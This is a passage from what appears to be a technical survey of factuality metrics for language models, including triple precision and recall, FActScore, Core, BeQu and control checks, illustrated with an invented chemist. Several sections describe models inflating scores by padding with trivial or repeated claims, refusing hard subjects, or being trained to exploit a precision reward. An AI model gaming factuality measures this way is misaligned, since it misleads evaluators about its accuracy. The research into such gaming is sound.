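| A | 36 of 40 entailed (0.90) | 1 of 5 entailed (0.20) | 37/45, or 0.82 | 0.55 |
| B | 8 of 10 entailed (0.80) | 6 of 10 entailed (0.60) | 14/20, or 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A scores higher when the evaluator pools the triples, because its long, accurate list about the singer outweighs its poor one about Lindqvist, but Model B scores higher when both subjects count equally. Pooling suits someone who wants to put all of a model's triples into a database and needs to know how many are sound. The average by subject is closer to what a user needs when asking about one subject and deciding how far to trust the answer.

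Pooling also lets a few very long lists skew the result. In BeQu, MiniMax M2.5 produced an average of 22 triples per subject across 500 subjects, but its longest list had about 1,800, a sixth of the total.

Giordano and Razniewski avoid this by sampling. For each model, they draw a subject at random, then draw one triple from that subject's list, and repeat until they have 1,000 triples for the judge. Each of model A's five triples about Lindqvist would have a 1 in 10 chance on any draw (1/2 × 1/5), and each of its 40 triples about the singer a 1 in 80 chance. The share of entailed triples in the sample estimates the average by subject without judging every triple. With 1,000 draws and a precision of about 0.64, the margin of error from drawing triples is about three percentage points either way.

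Equal weighting also has a drawback, because a subject with one triple counts as much as a subject with fifty. If model A replaced its five triples about Lindqvist with the single triple (Mara Lindqvist, instanceOf, human), its average would rise from 0.55 to 0.95.

### FActScore and the first precision-only scores

*FActScore* (2023) made this kind of score popular. It measures the share of short factual statements in an answer that a chosen source supports, averaged across answers. Min and colleagues, who designed it, tested it on biographies because they contain specific, checkable facts, and used Wikipedia as the source because it covers people well and rarely contradicts itself. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-generated list of the facts in each biography, and other annotators then labelled each fact supported, not supported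 or irrelevant.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with refusals as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Score without irrelevant facts (approximate) | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The last two rows follow from the label shares that Min and colleagues published. The choice of denominator mattered as much here as in the triple check. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, often copied text about other people or topics, and these irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator and counted as failures. Other facts were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier error. For example, one biography of the singer Ylona Garcia said she had appeared in a particular show, which Wikipedia did not support, and then added that it was a television show. Without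 the irrelevant facts, PerplexityAI would have scored about 14 points higher.

The label "not supported" also covered different kinds of cases. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, a single sentence in Wikipedia was enough to contradict each of 13. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, such as a role in *Cleopatra* that appeared neither on the actress Julia Faye's page nor on the film's. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes. In a separate check, they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT about little-known people and found support for three. With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but the check confirms that some unsupported facts are true.

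#### From human to automatic scoring

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program retrieves five passages from the person's own Wikipedia page, and a language model reads them with one fact and answers "True" or "False". An optional second test hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well the hidden word can be predicted from text in the corpus. When this test is used, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both. The second test helped when the language model relied on stereotypes. For example, a small Llama model answered "True" to the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second test rejected the claim. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

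Min and colleagues report that their automatic score differs from the human score by less than 2%. No single version they recommend came that close for all three systems. Llama with both tests gave InstructGPT 41.1% and ChatGPT 58.7%, both very close to the human scores, but gave PerplexityAI 61.6%, almost 10 points too low. ChatGPT as the judge, with retrieved passages, was within a point on PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high on the others. An evaluator with a new model and no human labels would not know which version's score to trust. The difference can also be small because wrong labels cancel out, and correcting a score for the judge's errors requires triples with known answers.

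Min (2023) lists scores for 12 models under both versions in the software's notes. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.99, so they rank the models almost identically, but the scores themselves differ. GPT-4 gets 73.1% under one version and 59.9% under the other.

#### Three assumptions

*FActScore* explicitly assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, makes the same assumptions.

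Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions, though the assumption that all claims matter equally has been harder to replace. *VeriScore*, by Song, Kim and Iyyer, addresses the first by leaving out unverifiable claims. Three-way labels separate contradicted claims from unsettled ones, and judges now receive explicit rules for handling conflicting passages.

### Higher scores without greater accuracy

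A model can raise its precision simply by saying less. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning. They suggest that models begin with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A model that stops after two sentences therefore leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong. BeQu shows the same effect within one model. When the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and 1 for obscure ones, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 11 triples per subject with a precision of 0.69. With the largest suggested range, it wrote 56 with a precision of 0.49, but recall of the reference triples rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

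Models with similar precision can differ widely in how many supported facts they give. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, scored 39.7% and 38.9% on FActScore, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per answer and Vicuna 46. A typical answer therefore contained roughly 7 supported facts from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna.

The FActScore software has a length penalty for this. It lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences. A release note on the package-tracking site Safety CLI likens it to the penalty in BLEU, a score for machine translation. In that form, with n as the number of facts, the multiplier for a short answer is

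penalty = e^(1 − 10 ÷ n)

The multiplier for Lindqvist's six triples is 0.51, which lowers precision from 0.50 to 0.26. The penalty deters one-line answers, but it doesn't help distinguish Alpaca from Vicuna, because Alpaca's 17 facts are well above the threshold. A fixed threshold is also unfair for obscure subjects, where an honest answer may contain only three facts.

#### Refusing the hard subjects

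A model can also improve its average by answering only when the subject is easy. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Suppose a model has a precision of 80% on five famous people and 20% on five obscure ones. Its average is 50%. If it declines to answer about the obscure people, its average rises to 80% without any of its answers becoming more accurate.

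FActScore averages only over answered prompts. BeQu's precision also excludes unanswered prompts, because an empty list contains no triples to sample. GPT-5.4's 32 empty lists for 100 people therefore don't affect its precision in that category.

If each refusal counts as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT in the human evaluation shrinks from 16 points to 8. But this gives "I don't know" the same score as an answer in which everything is false, which rewards guessing. *FActScore* recommends publishing the share of refusals and the average number of facts next to the score, which seems better because it measures caution and accuracy separately. Evaluators could also compare two models only on subjects that both answered. That would remove the advantage of skipping hard subjects, but it would also discard part of the test.

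#### Padding and repetition

A long answer can still score well without being informative, because a model can fill it with claims that are almost impossible to get wrong. Suppose the model adds three triples about Lindqvist, stating that she is human, a scientist and female. The encyclopedia's opening sentence describes her as a chemist and the next passage uses "she", so the judge labels all three entailed. Precision rises from 3/6 to 6/9, or 0.67. Precision on settled triples rises from 3/4 to 6/7, and the contradiction rate falls from 1/6 to 1/9. Every score improves, although the reader has learned almost nothing new. The gain is even larger with the length penalty. The multiplier for nine triples is 0.89, and the penalized score more than doubles, from 0.26 to 0.60.

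A model can also earn credit three times for one fact by stating Lindqvist's profession as "occupation, chemist", "profession, chemist" and "worked as, chemist". Removing triples with identical wording would not remove these repeats, because their wording differs.

Training a model to maximize a factuality score gives it an incentive to pad its answers that an ordinary model lacks. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model trained with precision as its only reward. Its precision rose by an average of 24.7 points across six benchmarks, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of its facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept a 23.1-point gain in precision. With a strong reward for detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, but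 its win rate fell to 45.7%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a later training method, FactGRPO. FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of "filler claims", which are true but do not address the prompt. Every tested method that answers at length produced such claims in about two fifths of its long answers. A rise in a precision score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more accurate once developers train on that score.

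### Selecting informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, propose a filter that runs after an extractor has split the text into claims and before the judge checks them. It selects the most informative set of claims in which no claim entails another. To measure how informative a claim is, the evaluator first writes down things that are true of almost any subject of that kind, such as "this is a person" and "this person exists". A small entailment model then estimates how probable each claim is, given these baseline statements:

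weight = −log P(claim | baseline statements)

A claim that follows from the baseline has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, and the evaluator can set the filter to drop it. If the claim that someone is a chemist has a probability of 0.01 and the claim that they are a scientist has a probability of 0.05, their weights are 4.6 and 3.0. The program then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight.

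Core would drop "human" from the nine triples about Lindqvist, because the baseline implies it. It would also drop "scientist", because "chemist" entails it and has the greater weight. "Female" would probably stay, since being a person does not imply it. Core would keep only one of the two prize triples, because winning the prize in 1970 entails winning it, so the invented prize would count as one failure instead of two. That leaves six triples, four of them entailed, for a precision of 0.67. The original six triples would shrink to five, three of them entailed, for a precision of 0.60. Padding would therefore raise precision by 7 points instead of 17.

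To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated claims. They then calculated FActScore with and without Core:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
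| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. Adding the filter put all the padded biographies below the ordinary ones. Repetition raised GPT-2's score only a little even without the filter, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can raise its score.

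In a second test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and appended padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies had a higher FActScore than the intact ones, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

These cases were deliberately extreme, but the filter also lowered the scores of ordinary text, by 4 points for biographies and by 12 points (from 83.4% to 71.3%) for answers to medical questions. Scores with and without Core are therefore not comparable. The filter also depends on small entailment models, though three different ones gave nearly the same results (correlations of 0.98 or more).

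*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a simpler "vacuity test" in a system that writes answers from retrieved documents. The test checks each sentence against the question alone and removes those that are trivially true. An evaluator could adapt this to triples by asking the judge whether each triple follows from the subject's type. That would remove "human" but not the three versions of Lindqvist's profession, so the evaluator would still need to remove triples that follow from others in the list.

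### Weighting claims by importance

Core's weights measure how surprising a claim is, not how much it matters. Lindqvist's exact birth date is hard to guess, but most readers would care more about the enzyme she isolated. An evaluator could instead weight each triple by importance and divide the weight of the entailed triples by the total weight. If the velase triple has weight 3 and the other five have weight 1 each, the weighted precision for Lindqvist is 5/8, or 0.63. If the model had got velase wrong and the birth year right, plain precision would still be 3/6, but weighted precision would fall to 3/8, or 0.38.

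Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how badly plain precision misses important errors. They collected long answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and was otherwise nearly unchanged. GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether the claim was true.

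| Questions | Score | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Single answer | Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Precision on vital claims | 82.7% | 75.4% |

For questions with a single answer, such as how many planets the solar system has, FActScore fell by only 6 points when that answer was wrong, while precision on vital claims fell by 24. Most of this difference comes from the number of claims each measure counts. An altered response contained about 22 claims, of which fewer than 5 were vital, so one error lowers plain precision by about 4.5 points and precision on vital claims by more than 20.

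The advantage nearly disappears for open-ended requests, where precision on vital claims fell by 7 points and FActScore by 5. GPT-4o labelled more than 11 claims per answer as vital, and Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. BeQu's prompt is also open-ended, so importance weights would probably change its scores less than those for direct questions.

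Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter measure that marks an answer as faulty if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified single answers but also 45.0% of the originals. Neither measure of precision could detect an answer from which GPT-4o had deleted the key fact, because the remaining claims were as well supported as before.

It is still unclear where the weights should come from. Wanner and colleagues suggest that the weights would have to match users' preferences and might differ by topic. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies importance weights to recall. Counting mentions is easy to automate, but it measures how familiar a fact is rather than how important it is. If most models mention Lindqvist's birthplace and only one mentions velase,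 the birthplace gets more weight.

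## Recall: how much of the reference the model covered

Precision doesn't measure what a model left out, so recall reverses the check. For each reference triple extracted from the corpus, the judge decides whether the model's list of triples entails it. The judge needs the whole list because a reference triple may follow only from several generated triples combined.

The two sentences from the encyclopedia article on Lindqvist yield eight reference triples:

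| Reference triple | What the model's list contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Mara Lindqvist, occupation, chemist) | The same fact | Entailed |
| (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala) | The same fact | Entailed |
| (Mara Lindqvist, year of birth, 1933) | Year of birth 1931 | Contradictory |
| (Mara Lindqvist, year of death, 2004) | Nothing | Neutral |
| (Mara Lindqvist, nationality, Swedish) | Only the birthplace | Neutral |
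| (Mara Lindqvist, isolated, velase) | The same fact | Entailed |
| (isolation of velase, year, 1962) | The isolation, without a date | Neutral |
| (isolation of velase, place, Lund University) | The isolation, without a place | Neutral |

The list covers three of the eight reference facts, so recall is 3/8, or 0.375. With a precision of 0.50, F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.375 ÷ 0.875, or 0.43. The wrong birth year lowers both precision and recall, since it is an unsupported claim and leaves the correct year uncovered. The prize lowers only precision, and the missing year of death lowers only recall. A lenient judge might count the nationality as covered, because most people born in Uppsala are Swedish, and that would raise recall to 4/8.

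Adding the passage "Lindqvist received the Aldén Prize in 1970" raises precision to 5/6 and recall to 5/10. The passage yields two more reference triples, and the model's list already covers both. F1 rises from 0.43 to 0.63. If the passage had instead contained two facts the model never mentioned, recall would have fallen to 3/10.

### What the reference triples contain

BeQu averages about 110 reference triples per subject. Llama 4 Scout extracted 16.8 of them from the Wikipedia article and 93.7 from the short snippets that the search engine returned with each web page. BeQu's recall therefore mainly measures how much of the snippets a model covers.

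Snippets are fragments, and some concern other subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski ran the reference triples through the precision check, the judge found support for 91.2% of those from Wikipedia, 56.2% of those from the web, and 64.1% overall. They attribute the difference between the sources mostly to failed searches and to noisy or off-topic triples, without saying how much each contributes. If every unsupported triple were invalid and impossible for a model to cover, a recall of 0.30 would mean that the model had covered 0.30/0.641, or 47%, of the valid triples. The real correction must be smaller, because some of the unsupported triples are valid facts that the search failed to find.

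Duplicate triples can raise or lower recall. If nine snippets repeat that Lindqvist was a chemist, the list grows from 8 triples to 17, the model covers 12 of them, and recall rises to 0.71. If the nine snippets repeat her correct birth year instead, recall drops to 3/17, or 0.18. Giordano and Razniewski describe no step that merges duplicates, and the averages for Wikipedia and the web add up to the total, so a fact that appears in both counts at least twice.

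The results suggest that such repetition is common. GPT-5 Nano wrote about 4 triples per subject, nearly all of them supported, yet covered about 10 reference triples (8.9% recall). GPT-5.4 wrote about 20, of which about 17 were supported, and covered about 29 reference triples. These figures are rough because they multiply averages, and one detailed triple can entail several different facts. Still, the simplest explanation for 4 triples covering 10 is that the reference list contains repeated facts. In effect, BeQu gives more weight to facts that many web pages mention.

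The list also contains trivia. A snippet about Lindqvist might yield the title of a lecture someone gave about her, and omitting it would lower recall as much as omitting velase. The list can contain falsehoods too. If the memorial page is in the corpus, (Mara Lindqvist, year of birth, 1931) becomes a ninth reference triple, the model's wrong year covers it, and recall rises to 4/9. A model that gave only the correct year would miss that triple. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, warn that measures of this kind can penalize a model for leaving out misinformation.

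Recall can depend more on who wrote the reference than on which model is tested. *VeriFact* (2025) introduces a benchmark with two sets of questions. For 649 questions from real conversations with chatbots, the reference consists of supported facts from the answers of four language models. For 447 questions from Reddit, it consists of facts from answers that people wrote. GPT-4o had a recall of 77.1% on the first set and 16.5% on the second, while its precision fell only from 85.1% to 80.7%. GPT-4o's answers contributed to the first reference, which explains some of its higher recall there, but the recall of Mistral 7B, which contributed nothing, also fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The questions differ as well, so the reference may not account for the whole drop. Still, models tend to mention the same facts as other models, which raises their recall against a reference written by models. A reference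 drawn from web text, like BeQu's, does not give them this advantage.

### Deciding whether a fact is covered

The judge has to recognize a fact even when the model words it differently. One model described Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length. BeQu's judge still labelled the reference triple (Ramal de Braga, type, branch line) neutral because no generated triple called it a branch line. In 7% of its explanations for neutral labels in the recall check, the judge wrote that the fact was not explicitly stated. If all of those labels were mistakes, average recall across the 20 models would be about 5 points higher.

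*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) studies this matching problem. In its example, a reference answer about influential film directors names Federico Fellini, but the model's answer calls him only "Il Maestro", so a program that compares names misses the match. The reference also names Ingmar Bergman, while the model's answer discusses a "Bergman Jr.", and a program that compares words may wrongly match the two.

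Their method first splits both texts into facts that make sense alone. For each reference fact, a program selects the generated facts with the most similar wording, and a language model checks whether they entail it. If they don't, the program selects a second group by similarity of meaning, using embeddings, and the model checks again. The model may accept a combination of candidates, though three were enough in nearly all cases. Ardestani and colleagues compared this method with word matching and with a single prompt containing all the reference and generated facts. The scores below are F1 for the matching decisions on their main sample of 900 cases, so they measure how well each method recognizes covered facts rather than how complete the answers are.

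| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Word matching worked tolerably well on QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose answers are lists of names, but failed completely on ExpertQA, whose answers are paragraphs written by specialists. The single prompt often linked a reference fact to itself instead of to a generated fact. The correct labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed well with human annotators on 80 pairs from each of two datasets (kappa of 0.87 and 0.82).

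The result also depends on how strict the checking model is. Among 50 difficult cases from each dataset, Ardestani and colleagues found that Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28%, for instance when the reference gave a specific year and the answer did not. Qwen did so in 6% to 14% but rejected more valid matches. People were usually more lenient than the language models. For example, they accepted a description of the town of Pittston that left out the county given in the reference. This leniency may help explain why BeQu's judge agreed with people less often on recall (75% of 100 triples) than on precision (84%).

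### Merging equivalent facts and dropping irrelevant ones

Dejl and colleagues tried to clean up the reference list before counting. They compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of a set of source texts:

- The entailment method splits the answer and the sources into claims, has a language model score each source claim for relevance to the question, and discards those with low scores. It then checks pairs of claims for entailment and merges claims that entail each other.
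- The question method has a model write questions about the texts, answer them once from the model's answer and once from each source, and compare the results.
- The end-to-end method gives one model the question, the sources and the answer, and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

Merging would solve the problem of the nine repeated snippets, because "occupation, chemist" and "worked as, chemist" entail each other and would count once. "Scientist" would remain a separate fact, since it does not entail "chemist". The relevance filter would help BeQu less. When the request is for every fact the model can give about Lindqvist, almost any fact about her is relevant, so the filter would mainly remove triples about other people.

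The entailment method is also expensive. With R claims in the answer and C in the sources, it needs

comparisons = 2 × R × C + C × (C − 1)

For a list of 20 generated triples and 110 reference triples, that comes to 16,390 comparisons per subject. BeQu's procedure would need 110, one for each reference triple. BeQu reduces the computation further by sampling 1,000 reference triples per model.

Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of each method by hand. The entailment method was fully correct in 48%, the question method in 66%, and the end-to-end method in 88%. They think the entailment method did badly because it checks claims without the surrounding text.

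This seems to contradict *LongRecall*, where the single prompt did much worse than the method with several steps. The amount of text may explain the difference. With Gemini, the single prompt scored 0.44 below *LongRecall* on RoMQA (108 correct answers per question on average), 0.34 below on QAMPARI (13 answers), and only 0.11 below on ExpertQA (6 claims per answer). Dejl and colleagues also found that the end-to-end method missed equivalent statements when the sources were long. BeQu's procedure lies between these designs because its judge receives the full list of generated triples but only one reference triple, so the prompt stays fairly short unless the model's list is very long.

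### A fixed number of facts

Another approach avoids the reference list altogether. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers. F1@K replaces ordinary recall with recall at K, the capped ratio of supported claims to a target number K introduced earlier. *FactCorrector* gives the formula as

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K), or 0 if no claim is supported

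*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for a fixed target on the grounds that nobody can list every fact a good answer to an open question should contain. It treats K as the number of supported facts a user wants.

With K set to 8, Lindqvist's three supported triples give a recall of 3/8 and an F1@K of 0.43, the same values as with the reference list. If the model then adds the three padding triples (human, scientist and female), precision rises to 6/9, recall at K doubles to 6/8, and F1@K rises to 0.71. Recall against the eight reference triples stays at 3/8 because the padding covers none of them, so that F1 rises only to 0.48.

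K is hard to choose. *FactCorrector* sets it to the median number of claims in the answers. If other models' answers get longer, the median rises and an unchanged answer scores lower.

### Weighting facts by relevance and salience

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, in *Beyond Precision*, keep a reference list but let some facts count for more. They retrieve documents for each prompt, extract facts from them, and group near-duplicates so that each fact appears once. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the prompt, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The weight of a fact is

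weight = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. Take α and β as 1, and suppose that Lindqvist's profession and her isolation of velase get 5 on both scales and the other six facts get 3. The first two then have a weight of 2 each and the others a weight of 1. The model covers 5 of the 10 units of weight, for a weighted recall of 0.50 instead of 0.375.

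Jafari and colleagues also ranked the facts by weight and calculated recall for only the top one or top five. They conclude that models cover a few highly important facts fairly well and the complete set less reliably. For their main comparison, they gave all facts equal weight (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongForm: precision | LongForm: recall |
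|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.3 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This is true on LongForm, a collection of varied writing tasks, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision, and for two of the others the gap was less than 3 points.

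The biography scores are too low to trust. The prompts cover the same people as *FActScore*, where ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. GPT-4o mini is a later model, so it is unlikely to have been right only 13% of the time. Its recall is also oddly low. The reference had an average of 11.4 facts per person, and GPT-4o mini's biographies covered about one of them each.

The retrieved evidence is a more likely cause. *FActScore* searches the person's Wikipedia page separately for each claim, whereas Jafari and colleagues retrieve one set of documents per prompt and compare every claim with it. If that set contains too little information or is partly about someone else, correct claims lack support and correct biographies miss the reference facts, so both scores fall. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, which fits this explanation.

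### Why a fact is missing

Low recall is not evidence of hallucination, because it shows only that the model left out facts in the reference. Omissions can still mislead. Dejl and colleagues describe answers that present only one side when the sources disagree, even though every sentence in such an answer may be supported.

The judge's labels help separate omissions from errors. Across the 20 models in BeQu's main ranking, the judge labelled 74.9% of the sampled reference triples neutral and 5.9% contradictory. A triple is contradictory when the model stated something that conflicts with it. For example, one model gave Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986, but the reference has 11 May 1989. More than nine in ten of the uncovered triples were neutral, which means the output did not address the fact, or did not address it clearly enough for the judge.

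Giordano and Razniewski conclude that models are limited more by what they leave out than by the accuracy of what they assert. They point out that precision reaches 92.8% while no model's recall exceeds 35%. But the two percentages are not directly comparable. A model can reach 100% precision with one safe triple, while 100% recall would require it to reproduce every snippet, including the noise. The 92.8% also comes from GPT-5 Nano, which produced only 4 triples per subject. The labels do support the narrower claim that the models asserted nothing about most of the uncovered triples, but they don't explain why.

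Short outputs partly explain low recall, since a list of 4 triples cannot cover much of a list of 110. But longer lists do not reliably cover more. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 13 triples per subject and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 37, yet both had a recall of about 25%. In Jafari and colleagues' LongFact test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per prompt and GPT-4o mini about 38, with recall of 44.4% and 42.6% respectively. GPT-5.4's recall did vary by about 7 points with the number of facts the prompt suggested.

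Refusal also lowers recall, because an empty list entails none of the reference facts. GPT-5.4 returned 32 empty lists, all for people, and its recall in that category was 13.5%. Without those 32 people, its recall would be about 20%, still below its 25% average for the other nine categories, so refusals explain much of the gap but not all of it.

Giordano and Razniewski's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with different amounts of reasoning give the clearest evidence that ignorance is not the only cause of low recall. At the lowest setting, Opus returned empty lists for 90 of 500 subjects, wrote 11 triples per subject and had a recall of 17.2%. At the highest setting, it returned 15 empty lists, wrote 23 triples per subject and reached 30.6%. Both settings use the same trained model, so the additional facts must have been available to it at the lower setting too. Excluding the empty lists would narrow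 the gap from 13.4 points to about 10.5, so most of the gain came from fuller lists rather than fewer empty ones. Giordano and Razniewski interpret the gain as a greater willingness to assert knowledge, which fits the accompanying fall in precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no comparable effect.

Reasoning may also help a model find facts it could not otherwise produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% when they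 reasoned first.

A strong model may therefore have stored much of what it leaves out. The comparison with BeQu is indirect, because Calderon and colleagues used only Wikipedia facts and asked specific questions, which give a model more cues than a request for everything it has stored. Missing knowledge matters more for small models. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had not stored 23% of the facts, and the version with 1 billion had not stored 85%.

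The direction of a fact matters too. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article introduced two things. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first concert there. Its response to a prompt about the club could omit the concert for the same reason.

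Some omissions would occur even if a model were given every fact. Dejl and colleagues gave five models three source texts for each of 500 Reddit questions and told them to answer comprehensively. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, covered 71% of the relevant facts by the question method and 83% by the end-to-end method. The weakest, Qwen 2.5 72B, covered 66% and 73%. The models didn't have to recall anything, so apart from any scoring mistakes, their omissions came from selecting and condensing.

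An evaluator could separate these causes by asking the model about the missing triples. If the model correctly answers that Lindqvist died in 2004, lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it left the year out of its list. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might still give the correct year in response to a different question.

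## Testing the measurement against known answers

Precision and recall depend on the model under test, but also on the extractor, the search program and the judge. An evaluator can measure how much those last three distort a score by running triples whose correct labels they already know. These triples are called positive controls if the corpus supports them and negative controls if it does not.

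The encyclopedia article on Mara Lindqvist yields eight reference triples, which can all serve as positive controls because the article is in the corpus. If the search keeps missing the passage "In 1962 she isolated the enzyme velase", the three triples about velase fail and the score is 5/8, or 0.63, even though every triple is correct. For a negative control, the evaluator can change her birthplace from Uppsala to Valparaíso. If the judge labels the altered triple entailed, it has made a mistake.

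### What BeQu's controls can reveal

For BeQu's positive control, Giordano and Razniewski took 7,479 triples that Llama 4 Scout had extracted from the Wikipedia articles of 500 subjects. They ran the precision check on these as if a model had generated them, and 91.5% came out as entailed. The 91.2% in the previous section comes from a larger run that also included web triples. For the negative control, they replaced the object of a Wikipedia triple with the object that another subject has for the same relation. Of 3,065 such triples, 2.2% (about 67) came out as entailed. A few of those may be true, since two people can share a nationality or a profession.

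Neither control is informative alone. A judge that labelled everything entailed would score a perfect 100% on the positive control, and a judge that labelled everything neutral would score a perfect 0% on the negative one. Even together, they leave some errors hidden:

| Source of error | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor misread the reference text | Lowers the score | Mostly hidden |
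| The search misses the evidence | Lowers the score | Hidden |
| The judge is too strict | Lowers the score | Hidden |
| The judge is too lenient | Hidden | Raises the score |
| The corpus lacks a true fact | Hidden | Hidden |
| An extractor misreads the tested model's prose | Hidden | Hidden |

About 640 of the Wikipedia triples failed the positive control, but this total combines several possible causes. Llama 4 Scout may have extracted a triple incorrectly, in which case the judge was right to reject it. The search may have missed the passage, or the judge may have required more exact wording. A web page may also have contradicted Wikipedia, in which case BeQu's rule makes the label neutral. To separate these causes, an evaluator could rerun the failed triples and give the judge the source paragraph directly. Triples that then pass had failed because of the search or a conflicting passage.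 A person could read the rest to separate extraction errors from the judge's errors.

The positive control can also miss a search failure if the judge labels a familiar Wikipedia fact "entailed" from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. Pairing true triples with passages about an unrelated subject would reveal this, because any "entailed" label would then be wrong.

Every triple in the positive control comes from a text in the corpus, so facts missing from the corpus can't affect the result. The 91.5% therefore doesn't show how often the procedure accepts true statements in general. The last row of the table doesn't apply to BeQu, because its models write triples themselves. An evaluator who extracts triples from prose needs a separate test, such as one using short biographies whose facts people have already listed.

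Giordano and Razniewski also tested the recall check by giving the judge the complete list of reference triples for a subject and asking whether the list entailed each triple. Every triple was in the list word for word, but the judge labelled only 92.9% as entailed. This check uses no search, so the remaining 7.1% comes from the judge or from the rule about conflicts. A model that reproduced the entire reference would score about 93% on recall.

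### Harder negative controls

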